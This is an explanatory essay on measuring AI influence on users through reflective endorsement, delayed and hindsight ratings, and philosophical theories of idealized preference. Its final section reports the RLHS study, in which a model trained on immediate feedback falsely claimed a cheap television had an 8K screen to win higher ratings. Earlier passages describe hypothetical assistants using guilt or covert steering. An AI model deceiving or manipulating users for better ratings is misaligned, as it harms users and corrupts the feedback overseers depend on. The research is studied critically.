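# Reflective endorsement and informed judgment as measures of AI influence on users

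## What these measures ask, and how they differ from satisfaction

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of a change in their own beliefs, values or actions after considering the change and how it came about. It is one way to judge how AI assistants affect their users. Several related measures differ from it mainly in what happens before the person is asked. The person may first be given time, learn the consequences, hear facts and opposing arguments, or discuss the question with others. The usual alternative is a satisfaction rating, such as a thumbs-up or a score out of five, which a user gives immediately after an answer or conversation.

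In a hypothetical case, a company updates its AI assistant, which then mentions duties to ageing parents more often. When a user asks whether to accept a job abroad, the assistant discusses the salary and the visa, and also who will drive her father to the hospital. Over several months, some users come to think that adult children owe their parents more care than they had thought. Thoughtful people, and whole cultures, disagree about whether that is right, and the company has to judge its update without settling the question.

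An evaluation can measure how much users' views changed, whether they liked the conversations, and whether they endorse the change on reflection. These results can differ. Ruth's views changed a lot and she gave every conversation five stars, but in the spring she decided that the assistant had used her guilt to influence her during a bad month. Daniel found the same assistant preachy, pressed thumbs-down and changed his mind only a little, but a year later he is glad he did.

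Experiments also show that chatbots can change people's judgments without this showing up in how much people like them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers who faced real dilemmas. Some participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the others read a fixed AI-written text. Although the researchers had told the models to recommend nothing and advocate no value, the people who conversed gave more weight to personal interests relative to their relations with others than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of this effect had faded by the next task. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict whose priorities changed. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which five-minute chats with a chatbot prompted to shift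 moral judgments did shift them, for two weeks, while neutral chats did not. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, so a company tracking only those ratings would have missed the difference in their effects.

### How far a view moved

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) gives exact definitions for the size of a change in belief. The researchers showed 304 American adults factual claims and contested opinions. Participants rated each one on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100 (certainly true, or complete agreement). The researchers blocked the midpoint so that everyone had to lean one way. Participants then read an AI-written reply and set the slider again.

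Subtracting 50 from each answer gives a number whose sign shows the person's stance and whose distance from zero shows its strength. Write $x_i$ for the initial belief, $x_p$ for the belief after the reply, and $a$ for the side the reply took, $+1$ for the claim and $-1$ against it. The belief switch scores 1 when $x_i$ and $x_p$ have opposite signs, which means that the person crossed the midpoint, and 0 when they do not. The belief shift is

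$$a\,(x_p - x_i),$$

the distance moved towards the AI's side, with negative values for movement away from it. Suppose the claim is that adult children should live near parents who need help, and the assistant supports it. A user who goes from 40 to 60 has crossed the midpoint and shifted by 20 points. A user who goes from 65 to 85 has also shifted by 20 points but has not switched, and a yes-or-no question about agreement would miss her entirely.

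Participants flipped to the AI's side in 21.0% of responses. In 28.7% they strengthened a view that already matched the AI's, in 9.0% they softened an opposing view, and in 22.1% they did not move. In the remaining 19.3% they moved away from the AI's position, partly because some misread which side it had taken. When the researchers sorted responses by the stance participants believed they had seen, that share fell to 12.2%. The average shift was 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. These figures come from single replies written in advance, with no follow-up.

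Neither formula measures whether the new belief is better than the old one. If the assistant argued that adult children owe their parents less, and users moved equally far in that direction, the scores would be identical. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so users who moved towards its position became more accurate, and the share of correct stances rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Agreement with the AI on the opinions rose by a similar amount, from 50.0% to 65.2%, but the data don't show whether that was an improvement. Some researchers include correctness in the score, which isn't possible for questions with no agreed answer, such as what children owe their parents. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) counts each shift as movement towards or away from a statement's known truth value, and reports a larger average movement towards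 accuracy among people who received personalized replies.

A lasting change is no easier to evaluate. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss twenty moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One reasoned from deontology, which grounds morality in rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which grounds it in overall well-being. Each chatbot strengthened participants' inclination toward its own theory. The effects were equally large (a partial eta-squared of 0.43 in both groups), and both were still present two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues take this persistence as a sign that participants had internalized the arguments. They may have, but a person can internalize a view she would rather not have, and the results were the same for two rival moral theories.

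Even measuring how much the assistant changed people's views requires a comparison group, because people also rethink their duties for other reasons, such as a parent falling ill. The company would therefore give the updated assistant to a randomly chosen exposed group, leave an unexposed group with the old one, and compare the average shift in the two.

### Asking for a verdict under better conditions

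If the size of a change says nothing about its merit, someone has to give a verdict on it. The person who changed can do so under conditions that run from none at all to conditions that nobody could meet. In order of demand:

- Satisfaction rating: nothing comes before the question. Ruth scores the reply while it is still on her screen. The score records things she is well placed to know, such as whether the reply was clear, kind and to the point.
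- Later rating: the researcher waits for days or months and asks again. The delay removes the mood of the moment. Flattery has time to wear off, and so does irritation at a lecture.
- Hindsight rating: the user first learns what followed from the AI's influence, or sees a simulation of what would follow, and then rates that influence. Ruth turned down the job abroad; by now she knows how much help her father needed and what staying cost her. This removes errors of prediction, since she no longer has to guess how things will turn out.
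- Informed judgment: the user receives relevant facts and opposing arguments before answering, or the researcher estimates statistically what she would think if she had them. Ruth might read what home care costs, what caring does to the health of those who provide it, and the best case for and against strong duties to parents. The additions correct ignorance and one-sidedness, including whatever the assistant left out.
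- Deliberated judgment: the user gets a balanced briefing and then takes part in a structured discussion with other people. Ruth sits down with someone who nursed a parent for ten years and someone who left home to get away from one. Discussion exposes reasons that she has never had to defend and situations that she has never had to imagine.
- Idealized preference: this is what the person would want with better knowledge, better reasoning and freedom from pressure. It would remove all of the errors above. Since nobody can supply those conditions in full, nobody can observe the result, and philosophers disagree about what the conditions should be. The other measures can only approximate it.

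Any of the measures between the two ends of this list can capture reflective endorsement if the question is about the change and its origin. If Ruth says in June that she still likes a conversation from January, she has only given a later rating. To endorse the change on reflection, she has to review what she used to think, what the assistant told her and why her view changed, and then approve of the change. Prompting this kind of reflection affects people's answers. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which people who first considered trade-offs or other perspectives stated more stable preferences.

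Stability is a modest virtue, though, since a mistaken view can be stable too. Each measure in the list demands more of the respondent and the researcher than the one before, but validity, the degree to which a measure tracks what it is used to stand for, does not necessarily rise as well. Each addition can introduce a new error. Luck can distort judgments made in hindsight. If Ruth's father had recovered within a week, she might regret a decision that was sensible given what she knew. A briefing reflects the emphasis of whoever wrote it. The question itself may also influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research on framing and on the wording and order of survey questions, and conclude that asking people for their preferences already affects how those preferences form. They also point to evidence that people often value an option more after choosing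 it, so Ruth may approve of her new view partly because she has already given up a job for it.

That last difficulty concerns her standpoint, which could be from before the influence, after it, or after further reflection. Last autumn, Ruth might have dreaded becoming someone who stays home for her father, but this summer she may think her earlier self was cold. A researcher who asks her only this summer has chosen her later view over her earlier one, whether or not the report of the results mentions it.

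### Endorsing the view, the process or the reliance

The question "Are you glad that the assistant influenced you?" combines three things that a person might approve of. The first is the new view, in this case that adult children owe their parents more care. The second is the process that produced it: what the assistant brought up, how often, whether it gave the other side, and whether users knew that an update had changed its behaviour. The third is continued reliance on the AI for help with such questions.

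People can accept one of these and reject another. Suppose Ruth, after a long talk with her brother, decides that the new view is correct. She still objects that the assistant kept raising her father when she had asked about a salary. Daniel thinks the assistant argued openly and fairly, but on further thought he finds its conclusion too strong. Leila approves of her new view and of how she reached it, but she now consults the assistant before every phone call to her mother and wants to stop.

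Ruth's position is consistent because she now has reasons for the view that are independent of the assistant. If the assistant's steering were her only reason for holding the view, rejecting that steering should also make her less sure of the view. A survey that covers only the view cannot distinguish these situations.

The classification rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, explicitly connect a user's view to the process that produced it. They count a distortion of someone's values as having occurred only when a transcript contains concrete evidence that the user adopted a value or moral stance from the AI and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal specifically because of the AI's influence. A user who gave up the new view because her sister argued against it would not qualify. Where the evidence is unclear, the label is "unknown", so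 silence does not count as approval. This strict rule can identify only people who noticed the influence and later said so.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) warns that users might be unaware of a chatbot's influence on their moral judgments. Wu and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how much each reply had influenced them. The average was 63.1 for replies in a neutral tone and 61.9 for highly confident ones, but only the neutral tone made people more likely to switch sides than a hesitant tone did. People who misjudge how much a reply moved them cannot easily judge whether they approve of the process, so researchers who want their judgment need to tell them what happened first.

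*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, version dated 21 January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its assistant, Claude. It asks Claude to avoid flattery and to avoid fostering excessive engagement or reliance where this is not in a person's genuine interest. It then gives a test for reliance: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Relying on Claude to write a program is acceptable if the user has no wish to learn to write one, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, the document recommends giving that support while showing care that she has other good sources of it. By the same reasoning, an assistant could keep track of a father's hospital appointments for one user, but should be slower to script every conversation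 with a father for another user who has said that she wants to learn to talk to him herself.

Because the criterion concerns what the person would endorse, Claude has to predict this during the conversation, and no one is required to ask her afterwards. The criterion guides a model's conduct but does not measure an outcome. Claude's prediction may be wrong, and Anthropic, which uses the document to train its models, acknowledges that their outputs might not always adhere to it. To learn whether users do endorse their reliance, the company would still have to ask them.

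### Judging a change across a whole population

Moral improvement is a change for the better in moral belief or conduct, not just a change that people like. Accounts differ on what makes such a change better, so a company that has altered how its assistant talks about parents has no agreed standard for judging whether the result is a moral improvement.

Lyu and colleagues point out that even modest shifts in individual moral tendencies could accumulate and alter public attitudes to contested decisions. Suppose a model update moves the average user's view of what they owe their parents by two points on a hundred-point slider. Hardly anyone would notice such a small change in themselves, let alone complain about it. But if it moves one user in fifty across the midpoint, then 200,000 out of ten million users have changed sides on the question. Satisfaction ratings could stay flat because each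 user rates a conversation and can't see the combined effect across all users.

The company's staff could judge the total by their own opinions about family duty, but they would then be judging their customers' morals. With endorsement measures, the users whose views changed judge the change themselves, under better conditions than at the end of a chat. The main advantage is that an assessor can evaluate a change in values without taking a side on it. However, users may endorse a change for the worse. A survey of users also leaves out the ageing parents and the siblings who share the work of caring for them, though they have a large stake in the new view.

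## What reflection is supposed to correct: theories of idealized preference

A user may endorse a change for the worse because she believes something false, reasons badly or has never heard the other side. Philosophers have tried to specify which of these defects a judgment must be free of before it deserves authority. Most of them were thinking about what is good for a person, or what makes a desire her own, rather than about surveys. They wanted to explain both without applying the same list of good things to everyone.

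Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds two intuitions behind the best-known full-information theories. The motivational intuition is that a person's good depends on something in her, since otherwise it is unclear why she should care about it. The epistemic intuition is that ignorance leads people to want the wrong things. Theories that combine the two define a person's good as whatever she would be motivated to pursue if she knew the facts. These motives still count as her own, even though nobody expects her ever to know all the facts.

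According to *On the limits of idealized values*, the general form of these theories is that a thing has intrinsic value, relative to a person, if and because she would favour it after some idealization procedure. The procedure might involve giving her full information, having her vividly imagine the facts, removing her biases, or holding a long argument between representatives of different perspectives.

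Many of these theories are about what is good for Ruth, but the view that changed is about what she owes her father. Staying home could be bad for her and still be her duty. When the company with the updated assistant surveys users, it therefore has to ask separately whether the change was good for her and whether she thinks the new view is right.

### Full information: Brandt, Harsanyi and Railton

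Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) tests desires one at a time. In the passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", or if that process would produce it. The person confronts the desire with relevant information, calling the information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Information is relevant, on Brandt's definition, if thinking about it would make a difference to the desire. Nobody tells the person what to want, and no desire fails because of its content. The condition is then:

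> A desire is rational for a person if and only if she would have it after repeatedly and vividly representing all available relevant information.

A researcher could approximate this with several short sessions over a month. Ruth would see figures and films about what home care costs and how caring affects carers' health, and the researcher would check whether she still wanted to stay near her father. The sessions would leave out most of the relevant facts, because they have room for perhaps a dozen. The researcher also cannot know which dozen to pick before trying them, because a fact's relevance depends on its effect on the desire.

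The economist John Harsanyi set out a similar idea in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). A person's true preferences, as opposed to the ones she shows, are those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. In a survey, this would mean testing whether Ruth understood the briefing, asking her to write out how she gets from the facts to her conclusion, and postponing the interview if she has not slept. A researcher can catch a contradiction in what she writes but can't confirm that she reasoned with the greatest possible care. Someone also has to decide which state of mind is best. It may not always be a calm one, since a daughter who has just come from her father's bedside may understand what he needs better than anyone who is calm.

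Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, turns the informed self into an adviser. A person's good, in Railton's formula, is "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Write $W_A(x)$ for "A wants x", and $A^+$ for A with those defects removed. Harsanyi's condition for a true preference is roughly

$$W_{A^+}(x),$$

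and Railton's condition for something's being good for A is

$$W_{A^+}\big(W_A(x)\big).$$

The extra step matters because the informed self and the actual self need different things. A fully informed Ruth would not want to talk to her father's doctor, because she would already know everything the doctor could tell her, but she would still want the actual Ruth to want that conversation. For moral questions, Railton also counts the interests of everyone affected equally, so a survey based on his model would have to include the father.

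A survey could brief Ruth and then ask what she would want her earlier self to care about, given what she was facing last autumn. The briefed Ruth would know a few more facts but could still be wrong. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that even a perfect adviser could recommend only what it could reliably convey to the actual person, because it would be irrational for her to adopt a desire she had no reasonable way to reach. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that Railton's analysis can achieve all its goals, and focuses on things a person wants for their own sake.

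### Endorsing a desire and its history: Frankfurt and Christman

Harry Frankfurt's account of 1971 requires no added information. People have first-order desires, such as the desire for a drug, and they also have desires about those desires. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition:

$$W_A(D \text{ moves } A).$$

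Course notes at Pomona College describe Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict and wanton. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants his desire to abstain to win, so the force driving him to the drug seems to him "a force other than his own". The wanton may have the same conflicting desires but has no preference about which wins. Leila, who consults the assistant before every phone call to her mother and wishes she didn't, is a mild case of the unwilling addict. A user with the same habit who has never wondered about it is closer to the wanton in this one respect, though both users might give the assistant five stars.

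Researchers can easily ask in a survey, "When this view gets you into the car on Sunday morning, do you want it to be what moves you?" But the answer covers only desires that the respondent has noticed, and it doesn't show how she came to have them. Her second-order volitions will agree perfectly with her first-order desires if the assistant altered both together.

The word "endorse" can also mean several different attitudes. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister observes that some theories of autonomy require a second-order desire, others a belief that one has a reason to act, and others the absence of alienation from one's motive. Killmister argues that such theories have trouble accounting for some kinds of people, and that two distinct forms of endorsement contribute to autonomy. A careful questionnaire would therefore ask Ruth separately whether she wants her new view to motivate her,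 whether she thinks she has good reason to act on it, and whether it feels like her own.

John Christman adds the missing history. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his original conditions, which come to this. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
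2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance;
3. her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

In later work Christman has the person reflect on the desire itself, in light of an adequate description of how it arose. The desire fails the test if she would feel alienated from it, unable to fit it into an acceptable story of her own life. The two versions can give different results for Ruth. She would have resisted the assistant's habit of bringing up her father in conversations about a salary, so her new view fails the original condition. But she has since talked the view over with her brother and regards it as her own, so it may well pass the later one.

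Christman's account is the easiest of these to build into a survey because the company has the records. The company could show each user when the update arrived, how often the assistant had mentioned her parents and which considerations it had left out, and then ask separately about resistance and alienation. It can't show the rest of the history, which might include a funeral, a film or a quarrel with a sister. No one can observe what she would have done if she had been paying attention to the process at the time.

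Thorough manipulation is a harder problem because the user judges how she formed her view using her current beliefs and values. If the assistant has also taught her that a wise adviser may steer people without telling them, she will find nothing to object to. The company can partly check for this by showing the same records to the unexposed group and asking whether they would accept such influence.

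### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) combined most of these corrections in one proposal for what a future superintelligent AI should aim at. Yudkowsky did not want the AI's programmers to write in their own values. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want Fred's volition.

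For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky proposes that the AI act on what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had "grown up farther together". Each phrase corrects a different defect. "Knew more" corrects factual mistakes, such as choosing the wrong box. "Thought faster" covers better plans that a person would find with another week to think. "The people we wished we were" covers motives that someone disowns. For example, Fred says he plans to kill Steve because Steve is dangerous, but he acts out of hatred, which he himself considers no reason to kill. Yudkowsky included "together" because people form their views among other people, and he did not want to extrapolate someone who makes every decision alone in a padded cell. The AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people cohere, and it extrapolates in the way that people would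 wish it to.

Yudkowsky defines three quantities that describe how an extrapolation can go wrong. A survey can measure them roughly, though it could not carry out the extrapolation itself.

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree on hearing it explained. At medium distance she would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at long distance she would find it incomprehensible. A researcher can note whether Ruth accepts a conclusion after five minutes, after a course of reading, or not at all.
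- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who would not want a banana if she got one and would complain if she didn't. A user who objects when the assistant mentions her parents, and also objects when it leaves them out, is muddled about the update.
- **Spread** is unpredictability, where extrapolation leads to several outcomes and nothing settles which. If similar users end up in different places after similar briefings, the researcher has found some.

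Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them. A strong, unmuddled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%, so a survey in this spirit has to ask how strongly people hold their views and how settled those views are. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be slow to accept a "yes" from distant future selves and quick to accept a "no". Under this rule, the company would withdraw the update on weaker evidence than it would need to promote it.

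Surveys still fall well short of this ideal, because respondents have learned a little more but have not become the people they wish they were. The proposal itself also has a problem. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in a question about cellular automata. If enough learning would turn one into the other, it is unclear whose wishes the result expresses. Yudkowsky raises the same doubt about Fred. His rule for dealings between people is that nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and that Fred's disagreement is final once he has heard the argument. A company would break this rule by overruling its users' protests on the grounds that they would agree if better informed.

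### Can one person compare every life?

All full-information theories assume that one person could take in everything relevant and then choose. Rosati (1995) describes "Ideal Advisor" accounts, in which an adviser learns what it would be like to live each of a person's possible lives and comes to want one of them for that person, or one of several that tie for best. This seems to solve the problem of comparing very different lives, even though no actual person could use the method.

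Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. The adviser has to know what each life is like from the inside, which takes more than a report of the facts, and some lives feel as they do partly because the person living them has never known another. For example, a woman who has spent her whole life in one village does not experience it as a choice against the city, and someone who remembers the city cannot have that experience. The adviser might live the lives one after another, forgetting each before the next began, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then have to rank the lives from a single point of view, and they supply conflicting ones. Sobel adds, in a remark that Murphy quotes, that the limits the theory removes help shape how people value things.

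Rosati objects that what a person can appreciate depends on her personality, and no one has all the traits needed to appreciate every life. If the adviser acquired them all, she would be someone else, and it is unclear why Ruth should defer to her. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, stresses the premise that gives this objection its force, which is that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about.

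In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati's charge that the theory identifies a person with her present motives and ignores her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu argues that those ideals are among her motives, so the informed self starts from them too. A defender of the theory can also retreat to smaller comparisons. Ruth only needs to compare the job abroad with staying, not rank every life open to her, and much less information bears on that comparison.

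After this retreat, the surveys can't be accused of attempting something impossible, but they still face a smaller version of the same difficulty. Spending ten years nursing a parent changes a person, and so does spending ten years away. A briefing can give Ruth testimony from both kinds of people, but she would still lack the experience of being either one.

### The same facts in different words and in a different order

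Researchers who agree on the facts still have to decide how to present them. Velleman (1988) objects to Brandt's definition because the same facts can be represented in many ways, and different representations move people differently. "Your father needs about two hours of help a day" and "your father can't button his own shirt" may describe the same morning, and a photograph of him trying would have a different effect from either sentence. Brandt asks for an ideally vivid representation, but there are many vivid ones, and choosing among them by their results would bring in the values he wanted to keep out.

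A defender of Brandt can count only the desires that persist under every reasonable presentation. This answer is coherent, and it suggests a good survey design, in which researchers randomly vary the wording and pictures and report which conclusions hold in all versions. But it leaves some questions unanswered, because people approve under one presentation and disapprove under another.

The order in which someone receives information creates a similar problem. If Ruth first hears from a woman who regrets leaving her mother, she may treat everything she later reads about carers' burnout as something she must accept to do the right thing. If she reads about burnout first, she may hear the same woman as someone who cannot forgive herself for a reasonable decision. Because each judgment influences the next, two versions of Ruth could receive identical information, make no mistakes and still reach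 different conclusions. Yudkowsky's spread covers this, and his response was to leave options open where people's futures diverge, and to have a young AI suspend itself or call a programmer if the result becomes too chaotic. *On the limits of idealized values* is less reassuring, saying that if several procedures give different answers, "it's on you" to decide which of them to trust.

Choices can similarly create conflict between a person's possible selves. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he doesn't. Knowing more facts need not resolve this conflict.

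### Why not simply use people's actual attitudes?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why philosophers who think that people's attitudes create value should care about improved attitudes at all. People naturally prefer judgments made under good conditions because those conditions help them discover facts that do not depend on what they think. Someone who wants to know the time, for example, prefers a reliable watch in good light. But these philosophers cannot give that reason, since on their view there is no independent fact about value to discover. Without that reason, Enoch argues, idealizing people's attitudes looks like a device for avoiding embarrassing results.

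Defenders of idealization reply that colour may also depend on human responses, yet people rightly trust how a tomato looks in daylight over how it looks under a blue lamp. Sobel also defended idealization, and Enoch answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Enoch repeats the original objection that these philosophers count only some of our actual responses and owe a reason for the selection.

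The company can avoid part of this dispute by saying what each correction is for. If Ruth wants her father to be safe and wrongly believes that he can manage the stairs, correcting the belief serves an aim she already has. As in the case of Fred and the diamond, this requires no theory of value. Replacing her guilt with calm is different, because she may think that guilt is the appropriate feeling. The closer a correction comes to changing what she cares about, the more the company needs an answer to Enoch's question. It needs one most if it treats her verdict as making the change good, rather than as evidence that the change is good or as a choice to be respected. Whether reflection brings people closer to moral truth is a separate dispute.

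### Preferences that deprivation has shaped

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used it to ask why a just society should be measured by how well it satisfies people's wants, when people adjust their wants to what they can get. The fox would say he loses nothing by going without the grapes, but he thinks so only because he believes he can't have them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, people make this adjustment unconsciously, to escape the pain of wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Sen and Williams describe a political version, in which someone under a harsh regime lacks the courage to desire freedom or the experience to conceive of it.

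Nadia is the youngest of four, and her family always assumed she would stay. At sixteen she stopped thinking about university. When the updated assistant emphasizes the value of duties to parents, she agrees, and she still does after every briefing. Tomas left home at nineteen because there was no work, could rarely afford the flight back, and came to think that grown children owe their parents little. He rejects the assistant's new emphasis just as steadily. Either may be right about family duty, but each holds the view that makes a constrained life easier to bear, and reflection alone may never change it.

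Some of these accounts handle this problem better than others. Under Brandt's condition, Nadia's desire to stay counts as irrational only if learning certain facts would remove it, such as that a scholarship was within her reach. Railton's adviser knows much more, but he advises her in her actual situation, so if her options are truly closed, he might want her to want what she can have. Frankfurt's account doesn't help, because desires about desires can adapt too. Yudkowsky's proposal would take into account Nadia's wish to be different, if she has one or would form one in better company.

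Christman's condition comes closest to identifying what is wrong with a sour-grapes preference, which is how it arose. Nadia might object if she learned that she gave up university because she believed it impossible. But someone would have to tell her, because the process was unconscious, and she may have become less ready to object as her hopes shrank. Christman can disqualify reflection that takes place under distorting influences, but someone must then decide which upbringings are distorting.

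Another group of philosophers looks at what people want as well as how they came to want it. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Martha Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and she judges them against a list of central human capabilities. She describes a wife who put up with her husband's abuse and had no idea that he was violating her rights. Nussbaum thinks something is wrong with that preference and that policy should give it less weight than a preference for defending one's bodily integrity. Serene Khader also appeals to flourishing but worries about insulting the people concerned. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she treats oppressed people as agents making reasonable choices among poor options, and faults a preference when it fails to lead to a flourishing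 life. Others defend many adapted preferences as fully rational and would let people judge for themselves which of their adapted preferences are good, so Nadia would judge her own.

Nussbaum and Khader can handle the hard cases because they are willing to say what a good life contains. The company turned to endorsement to avoid taking such a position on family duty. It could still keep a short list of grave harms, so that approval from a user who is being beaten, or who has no access to her own money, never counts in the update's favour. It could ask all other users what alternatives they had and report the results separately, so that readers can see whether approval of the new view came mostly from people who could never have chosen otherwise.

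### What a practical measure can claim

Suppose the company finds that 70% of users whose views changed approve of the change. That result could support a claim like this: "Seventy per cent still approved after we had shown them how the update worked and how often it had raised the subject, corrected two common errors about the cost of care, and given them the best case against the new view, in three different wordings." Each item describes a defect and what the researchers did to address it, so a critic can dispute the item or ask for another. The result can't support the claim that "users would endorse this change on ideal reflection", because nobody has met any of the conditions above and the conditions themselves conflict.

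The company should also list the defects it did not correct: respondents had no experience of some other ways of living, had not noticed some of their own motives, and had wants that had adapted to their circumstances before they used the assistant. It should not assume that correcting four defects out of ten brings people four-tenths of the way to what they would ideally want. Someone who learns about the burdens of caring for others, but not what carers value in it, may end up further from what she would ideally want than she was before.

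## Asking users again later

Haste is the cheapest defect to correct. A company that wants more than a first impression can let some time pass, or let its users find out what happened next, and then repeat its question. In the simplest version, the researcher:

1. records a rating as soon as the conversation ends, along with the user's current position on the view under study;
2. waits for a fixed period, or until the user knows some of the consequences;
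3. asks the same question in the same words, without reminding her of her first answer;
4. subtracts the first rating from the second for each user, and reports how the differences are spread as well as their average.

The spread matters because opposite changes cancel out in the average. If Ruth's rating goes from 5 in January to 2 in June while Daniel's goes from 2 to 5, the average change is zero, even though both reversed their verdicts.

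The result also depends on how the follow-up is done. Unless the researcher shows Ruth the January transcript before asking, she will be judging her memory of the conversation after months of hospital visits, rather than the conversation itself. A company that follows up only its happiest users will see ratings fall even if nothing went wrong, because some of those users were just having a good day and a five-star rating can only go down. It should follow up a random sample instead, and ask users of the old assistant the same questions for comparison, since their ratings drift too.

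Many users will not answer. Suppose the company writes to 1,000 people whose views changed, 400 reply, and 320 of those approve of the change. Approval among those who replied is 80%, but the true figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32%, if everyone who didn't reply disapproves, to 92%, if they all approve. Those who reply are unlikely to be a random sample, since people who came to resent the assistant may have deleted it.

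### Simulated hindsight in an online shop

Real consequences take time, and it would be wrong to let people suffer bad ones just to collect their ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences instead. They want to repair reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training assistants in which people judge a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers they would judge well. When an answer's value depends on what the user does next, the judge has to guess the outcome, and the answer itself influences the guess. A model can therefore earn a better rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic.

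The difference between the two kinds of feedback comes down to whose beliefs fill the gap. Let $s$ be the user's situation after the conversation and $EU(s)$ the utility she can expect from it, given what she goes on to do. Then, in simplified notation,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[EU(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[EU(s)],$$

where $b$ is what the user believes about her situation after talking to the assistant, and $w$ is what a separate simulator of the world predicts. The assistant can raise the foresight value by changing $b$. It can't raise the hindsight value in this way as long as the developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's input. The simulator may be wrong about the world, but Liang and colleagues argue that its errors give the assistant no reward for deception, because nothing the assistant tells the user affects them.

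They tested the idea mainly in an imaginary online shop. A customer needs a television with one essential feature, such as an 8K screen, and can choose among three models or leave. The chatbot has a table of features and prices, but the customer has to ask for this information. After the customer decides, the simulator reveals whether the purchase has the feature. The evaluator waits until then to say which of two shops gave better service. During training, a larger language model played the customer, the simulator and the evaluator, so none of the training feedback came from people.

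The researchers scored what the customer actually got as follows:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if she buys nothing,} \\ -1 & \text{if her purchase lacks the essential feature,} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price that would have met her need}}{\text{price she paid}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In one example, a customer chooses among three televisions. Two have 8K screens and cost \$1,860 and \$1,438. The third costs \$1,010, and the table doesn't specify its resolution. A customer who buys the \$1,438 set scores 1, and one who buys the \$1,860 set scores 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77. A model trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the cheapest set was also 8K, and the customer bought it. A model trained with hindsight recommended the \$1,438 set.

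One small model trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average utility fell to −0.71. Training the same model with simulated outcomes gave a lower satisfaction of 0.41 but a higher utility of 0.18. Customers were less satisfied when told that a product lacked what they wanted, but the information left them better off. When the researchers used the small model itself as the simulator instead of a larger one, utility was still positive, at 0.12.

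They then recruited 200 people in the United States and assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people talked to the RLHF model and ten to the RLHS model. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 as soon as they had decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again, although people who had bought nothing received no new information. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

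| | RLHF model | RLHS model |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first row would see two equally good products. The researchers also found that higher immediate ratings went with higher utility among people who had used the RLHS model, but they found no significant correlation among those who had used the RLHF model ($p = 0.47$). In this experiment, the researchers could learn something about the quality of the advice from users' satisfaction only when the adviser was fairly honest, and they could not have told from the ratings alone which adviser that was.

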